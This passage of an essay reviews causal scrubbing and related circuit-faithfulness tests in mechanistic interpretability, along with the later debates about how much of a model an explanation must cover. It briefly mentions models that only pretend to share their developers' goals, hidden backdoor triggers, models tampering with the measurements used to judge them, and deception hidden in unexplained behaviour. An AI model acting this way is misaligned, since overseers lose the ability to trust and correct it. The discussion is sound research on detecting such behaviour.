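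Redwood's algorithm counts an input as a match for itself, so when the dataset contains no other match, the "swap" puts back the same activation and the model performs as before. A claim about a very rare feature can therefore get a high score because the test hardly changed anything. Redwood suggests generating matching inputs instead of searching the dataset for them. Reporting how often a swap used a different input would also help.

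Causal scrubbing also requires exact matches, so it won't exchange an input with the value 0.50 for one with 0.51. Yet researchers accept hypotheses that score well below 100%, and so are only approximately right. Redwood acknowledges this inconsistency. For the parenthesis checker, the researchers partly worked around the exact-matching requirement by predicting a head's activation from the proportion of opening parentheses. They then treated the difference between the predicted and real activations as unimportant and swapped it freely. The loss hardly changed, which supported their account of how the model represents the proportion.

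### How much the ablation method matters

Most later studies score circuits with simpler tests than causal scrubbing, but they face many of the same choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* varied them one by one for the indirect-object circuit:

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole nodes raised the score substantially.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation.
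- Ablating at every token position, instead of only where the circuit requires it, lowered the score.
- Prompts that named the two people in one order scored higher than prompts with the other order.

The version closest to the circuit's original description had a median score well above 100%. If the original researchers had seen that score instead of 87%, they might have chosen a different circuit.

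Newer models show the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds small circuits by replacing the activations on all other connections with activations from an altered prompt. With mean activations instead, two circuits for completing code documentation, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00, while a circuit for the same task in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that still scored well after a change of method generally contained most of the network, so the sensitivity seems to grow with the number of connections ablated.

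Resampling is sometimes harsher than mean ablation, as it was in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which trained models with most weights set to zero to make their circuits easier to read. In early results, one part of the causal scrubbing test alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The paper used mean ablation and acknowledged that its circuits were not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing.

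Which connections the test keeps can matter even more. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task. They compared a test that keeps only a circuit's chosen connections with a looser one that keeps every outgoing connection from the same components. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher on the looser test. Variengien gave a difference of this kind as his second reason for the gap in his results.

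Some findings hold when the ablation method changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers in five models. Removing the circuit for one task often damaged performance on another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Their conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested ways to find backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75 depending on the replacement value, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's own ranking, which accounts for how heads compensate for each other, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacement values. A test that fits the question may be less sensitive to the choice of ablation method.

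Prompts are another source of variation. Wu and colleagues looked for the circuits that GPT-2 small uses to match verbs to singular or plural subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no connections with those for the other. A score averaged over both groups could hide that the model handles them differently.

But circuits that look different can perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues kept the copying task the same and changed only how common the words were. Their search found different circuits for rare and common words, but the connections specific to one frequency group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups' circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on words of similar frequency also found different circuits that worked equally well,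 so a high score for one circuit doesn't show that it is the only correct description.

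## What Redwood concluded, and how explanations are judged now

When Redwood Research published causal scrubbing in December 2022, its researchers expected the method to be "a big part of the methodology" in their future interpretability work. They wanted to use it to check explanations written by people and to guide automated searches for new ones. Some of the uses they hoped for didn't require anyone to understand the explanations. For example, a program might compare explanations of why a trusted model and an untrusted model take similar actions, and check the structure of those explanations for signs that the untrusted model is only pretending to share its developers' goals.

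### Redwood's change of mind

A few months later, one of the researchers commented on the Redwood Research post that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. They couldn't tell whether a score of 20% or 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong, or mostly right with some minor factors missing. They would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. With the scores they had, they didn't know whether the explanations were good enough for safety work or "so wrong as to be basically useless".

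The comment proposed that researchers keep using the score to search for explanations, but judge those explanations by whether they help with some further task. Such tasks could include constructing inputs that make the model fail, or telling which of several mechanisms the model is using. Developers already treat language models this way, training them to predict text but judging them largely by whether they can do useful things.

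In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Shlegeris and Greenblatt, who had both worked on causal scrubbing, describe in more detail how the doubts grew. Redwood applied the method to various explanations that researchers had proposed over the years, and the numbers were much less impressive than they had expected. Shlegeris says the turning point came around December 2022, the same month the method came out. Redwood was running a bootcamp on mechanistic interpretability, and during a week's break he wondered whether the field deserved so much of their effort. Greenblatt adds that the literature had led him and his colleagues to overestimate how much researchers understood, though he allows that he and his colleagues may not have read it carefully enough. By the end of March 2023, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* reported that Redwood was moving away from circuit-style interpretability.

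Another reason, besides the low scores, was Greenblatt's long study of how small language models, with two to four layers, predict whether the next word is "is" or "was". He picked this task because it accounts for a relatively large part of such a model's loss, whereas most researchers pick behaviours that look easy to explain. He rewrote the models as sums of terms. First-order terms describe how individual words affect the prediction, second-order terms adjust those effects, and so on. He then read a lot of random web text to see what each term did.

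He found many small heuristics, such as paying more attention to a word if it has a capital letter, and other terms that partly cancel them. He saw no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics "except by training a machine learning model". Most of this work was never published, so outsiders can't check it, and he warns that results on small models may not fully transfer to large ones. But his findings support the low scores without depending on the causal scrubbing algorithm.

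Greenblatt concluded that researchers often find one mechanism behind a behaviour and write as if it were the whole explanation. If they strengthen some part of a network and the behaviour changes as predicted, they have found one way the network produces that behaviour. But there may be many others, and some may matter more. Researchers can only tell if they also measure how much of the total effect their mechanism accounts for.

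In a January 2024 review under the Redwood Research post, Shlegeris called causal scrubbing a solid intellectual contribution and thought its score was, "by a pretty large margin", the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. The method mainly produced negative results, which helped persuade Redwood to abandon interpretability. He was glad of that, because he had come to wish Redwood had never tried to produce faithful explanations. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy.

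He thought the results had had little influence on anyone else, and suggested three reasons why few people had built on the method:

- It is annoying to implement.
- It makes explanations look bad, so researchers have little incentive to get it working. In his opinion the explanations look bad because they are unimpressive.
- Interpretability researchers weren't very focused on checking whether their explanations were faithful, and Redwood hadn't persuaded many of them that a low score meant an explanation was importantly wrong.

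Lawrence Chan agreed with much of this but replied that people had used the method with decent success on toy models. He had written his own version to check an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), and the explanation held up well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles set by Stephen Casper.

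Chan's examples are relevant to the second reason on the list. If a test gives low scores to nearly every explanation of a real language model, the explanations may be poor, or the test may be too strict. One of the first commenters on the post had already worried that the test was too strict. The modular arithmetic result shows that a good explanation can pass, at least when the network is small and its task is exact. The test may still be too strict for larger, noisier networks.

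Thomas Kwa asked whether Shlegeris's pessimism also applied to circuits without labels, where researchers identify the part of the network that does a task but don't say what each piece means. Another commenter answered that Shlegeris had meant explanations that people can fully understand, and had no strong opinion about unlabelled circuits. So the pessimism doesn't necessarily extend to automated circuit searches like ACDC.

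In the podcast, both researchers go further and say that Redwood should probably not have done interpretability at all. Shlegeris thinks that if they did do it, they should have worked like biologists with the first microscope, asking simple questions about networks and reporting what they saw, without building elaborate methods first. They learned a similar lesson from a later project, in which they tried to detect backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) while a model was running. They began with complicated methods partly inspired by causal scrubbing, but simple baselines did better.

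### Does an explanation need to cover 99%?

Even with a perfect measure of how much an explanation covers, researchers would still have to decide how much is enough. Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues debated this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023). Greenblatt and Shlegeris argued for a very high standard, and Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued against it.

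Greenblatt roughly calculated that an explanation of a large model needs to cover about 99% of its performance. As in Chan's example, a much weaker model can already make most of the improvement over a trivial predictor. Suppose guessing from word frequencies alone gives a loss of 7, a small model reaches 3.0, a good model 2.1 and the best model 2.0. An explanation of the best model that reaches 2.1 covers (7 − 2.1) / (7 − 2.0) = 98% of its performance, but it may leave out everything the best model can do that the good model can't. Greenblatt estimated that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was about this size. If only the best model has the dangerous abilities, a 98% explanation could miss all of them.

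Nanda asked whether it would help to instead measure how much of the gap between GPT-4 and the much smaller GPT-2 an explanation covers. The reply was that this only rescales the number. In the example above, the same explanation would cover (3.0 − 2.1) / (3.0 − 2.0) = 90% of the gap between the small model and the best one, and researchers would still have to decide whether 90% was enough. Greenblatt preferred to convert the loss into the training compute normally needed to reach it, so that researchers at least know which weaker model their explanation is equivalent to.

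Nanda found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but still doubted that anything like 99% was necessary. He gave several reasons:

- **Partial explanations can be useful.** Understanding an important part of how a model does something, or the gist of it, may be enough for a given purpose.
- **Differences between models may be concentrated.** He thought GPT-4 was better mainly because it got a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 got wrong, and less because it was 1% better everywhere.
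- **Ablations disturb the model.** A swapped-in activation may carry odd information, or upset a balance between two heads that partly cancel each other. Some of the lost performance may come from this disturbance, so it need not mean that the explanation missed a separate algorithm.

The Redwood researchers saw no reason to blame the performance drop on clumsy ablation when the explanation might be wrong. But they were open, in theory, to retraining the rest of the network around the explanation, which could remove some of the disturbance. This seems a fair test of Nanda's claim. If a little retraining restores performance, the ablation was probably to blame, though a network given enough freedom to retrain could also relearn whatever the explanation left out.

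On the second point, the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. An average score can't show whether an explanation includes the important differences if those lie in a few places, and the Redwood side made the same complaint. They suggested a more direct test. Researchers would choose a task on which a large model does far better than a small one, extract an explanation from the large model and add it to the small one. The explanation would succeed if the small model then got 80% of the way to the large model's performance.

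They also disagreed about how to read the field's best results. Nanda pointed to the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small, which Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing had studied. When earlier parts of the network predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head makes that word less likely. Unusually, the researchers tested their explanation on the full range of text instead of on selected prompts. Restricting the head to copy suppression preserved 77% of its effect on the loss. With a more specific account of what determines where the head attends, the figure fell to 30–40%.

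Nanda added that, as far as he knew, they had found no examples in which the head helped by doing anything else. The reply was that 30–40% is not a complete explanation, and that safety might need "many nines of reliability". The case resembles Redwood's experience with the parenthesis checker, where the score also fell as the hypothesis became more specific. The researchers seem to have a good description of what the head does, but a much weaker one of how it does it.

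The participants also disagreed about induction heads. Nanda thought that finding these heads in model after model showed that networks have real structure, even if they are messy. The Redwood side estimated that simple code for strict induction would recover perhaps 10–20% of what the heads contribute. A simple description of a neuron that activates on French text has a similar problem, since a model may have many such neurons and they can't all be doing the same job. If researchers predicted the neuron's activation from "this is French" and subtracted the prediction from the real value, the remainder might hold much of what the model uses.

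In the comments on Greenblatt and colleagues' post, John Wentworth wrote that 99% was a reasonable everyday standard, but suggested applying it to smaller claims. Researchers could look for a few variables inside a network that almost completely determine another variable, which would let them rule out every other influence before they had a full explanation. Rohin Shah replied that circuit research already tries to do this, and that the hard part is reaching 99% "even on pieces of behavior" while keeping the circuit small.

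The argument resumed in May 2025 in the comments on Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. One commenter suggested that if an explanation covered 99.9% of a model, people could run the explanation instead and leave out any deception hidden in the last 0.1%. A participant in the earlier dialogue agreed in principle, but said that no explanation so far had covered more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts it addressed. Another reply disputed how the word "understand" was being used. Redwood's own scores were sometimes higher than 20–50%, but the parenthesis checker's score was measured from a lenient zero point, and the induction study used text that favoured induction.

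### Testing circuits more carefully

Many researchers have continued to look for faithful circuits, with more systematic tests. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for three criteria: a circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be localised in the circuit, and the circuit should have no superfluous parts. They tested six circuits from the literature. Circuits that researchers had built into a model met these criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

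The MIB benchmark followed in 2025. It has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find where a network represents particular variables. Both tracks use the same four tasks, and the benchmark provides separate data for developing and tuning a method, as well as a public leaderboard. It includes indirect object identification and arithmetic because researchers have studied them so much, along with two sets of multiple-choice questions chosen because nobody had studied them. This partly answers the complaint that researchers choose behaviours that are easy to explain. Scores on a shared benchmark are also comparable, unlike Redwood's scores for different models, but a high rank doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

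Researchers have also changed the parts they build circuits from. A whole attention head or neuron often has several roles, so many now use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features at a time. These features are often easy to label, but a clear label doesn't guarantee that the network uses the feature. In a comment on Greenblatt and colleagues' post, Lucius Bushnaq illustrated the problem with an imaginary model that draws animals. Its later layers use only fifty variables, such as furriness and tail length. An autoencoder might still find a "giraffe" feature because giraffes form a distinct cluster in the data, even though no later layer represents giraffes as such.

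The commenter nostalgebraist replied that real language models handle a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time, so sparse features suit them better than they suit the drawing model. Sam Marks described a control experiment in which he and his collaborators trained autoencoders on a small language model, then on the same model with randomised weights. If the features came only from patterns in the text, both sets should have looked equally good. The randomised model's features looked much worse. Most had no obvious pattern, and the best simply responded to particular words. So the model's training matters, though the experiment doesn't show that the model uses any particular feature in the way its label suggests.

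Other researchers train simpler networks, such as the weight-sparse transformers. Some, including Makou and colleagues, look for a core shared by different circuits for the same task. If such cores are common, researchers should compare what circuits compute as well as which connections they contain.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is therefore a well-defined question. They also require explanations to be falsifiable. Causal abstraction now allows for degrees of faithfulness. Shlegeris could accept all of this and remain pessimistic, because he doubts that researchers can *find* faithful explanations of large models that people can understand.

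### Judging methods by their usefulness

If researchers can't find faithful explanations, they can judge work on model internals by whether it helps with another task, as Shlegeris recommended in his 2024 review. One of his examples was detecting measurement tampering, in which a model manipulates the measurements people use to judge it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in this direction. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that the team now grounds its work in proxy tasks, which stand in for important safety problems and can be tested on today's models. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for an 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. In the interview, Nanda says he has become a convert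 to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a particular property from a model's activations. He wants a portfolio of such methods, each adding some confidence that a system is safe. Since Shlegeris thought causal scrubbing had little influence outside Redwood, the two groups may have reached similar conclusions independently.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt see some support for modest methods in Anthropic's auditing games, in which investigators try to find what is wrong with a model. So far, investigators have succeeded by noticing that individual features were active, without a detailed explanation of the model. Greenblatt suspects that even weaker tools would have worked. He also worried that Anthropic planned to rely on interpretability in a way that didn't make sense, given how slowly the field had progressed.

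Some newer tools describe activations in words, which raises the question of faithfulness again. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that such a tool might report that a model was "reasoning about being evaluated" when the activation contains no such information. The essay accepts that these tools can be useful, but says that "usefulness is not the same as understanding" and that researchers should be honest about which one they are measuring. A proxy task can expose a false description only if researchers already know the right answer, for example because they trained the model to have a particular secret. They have no such answer when they use the tool to look for something unknown in a new model.
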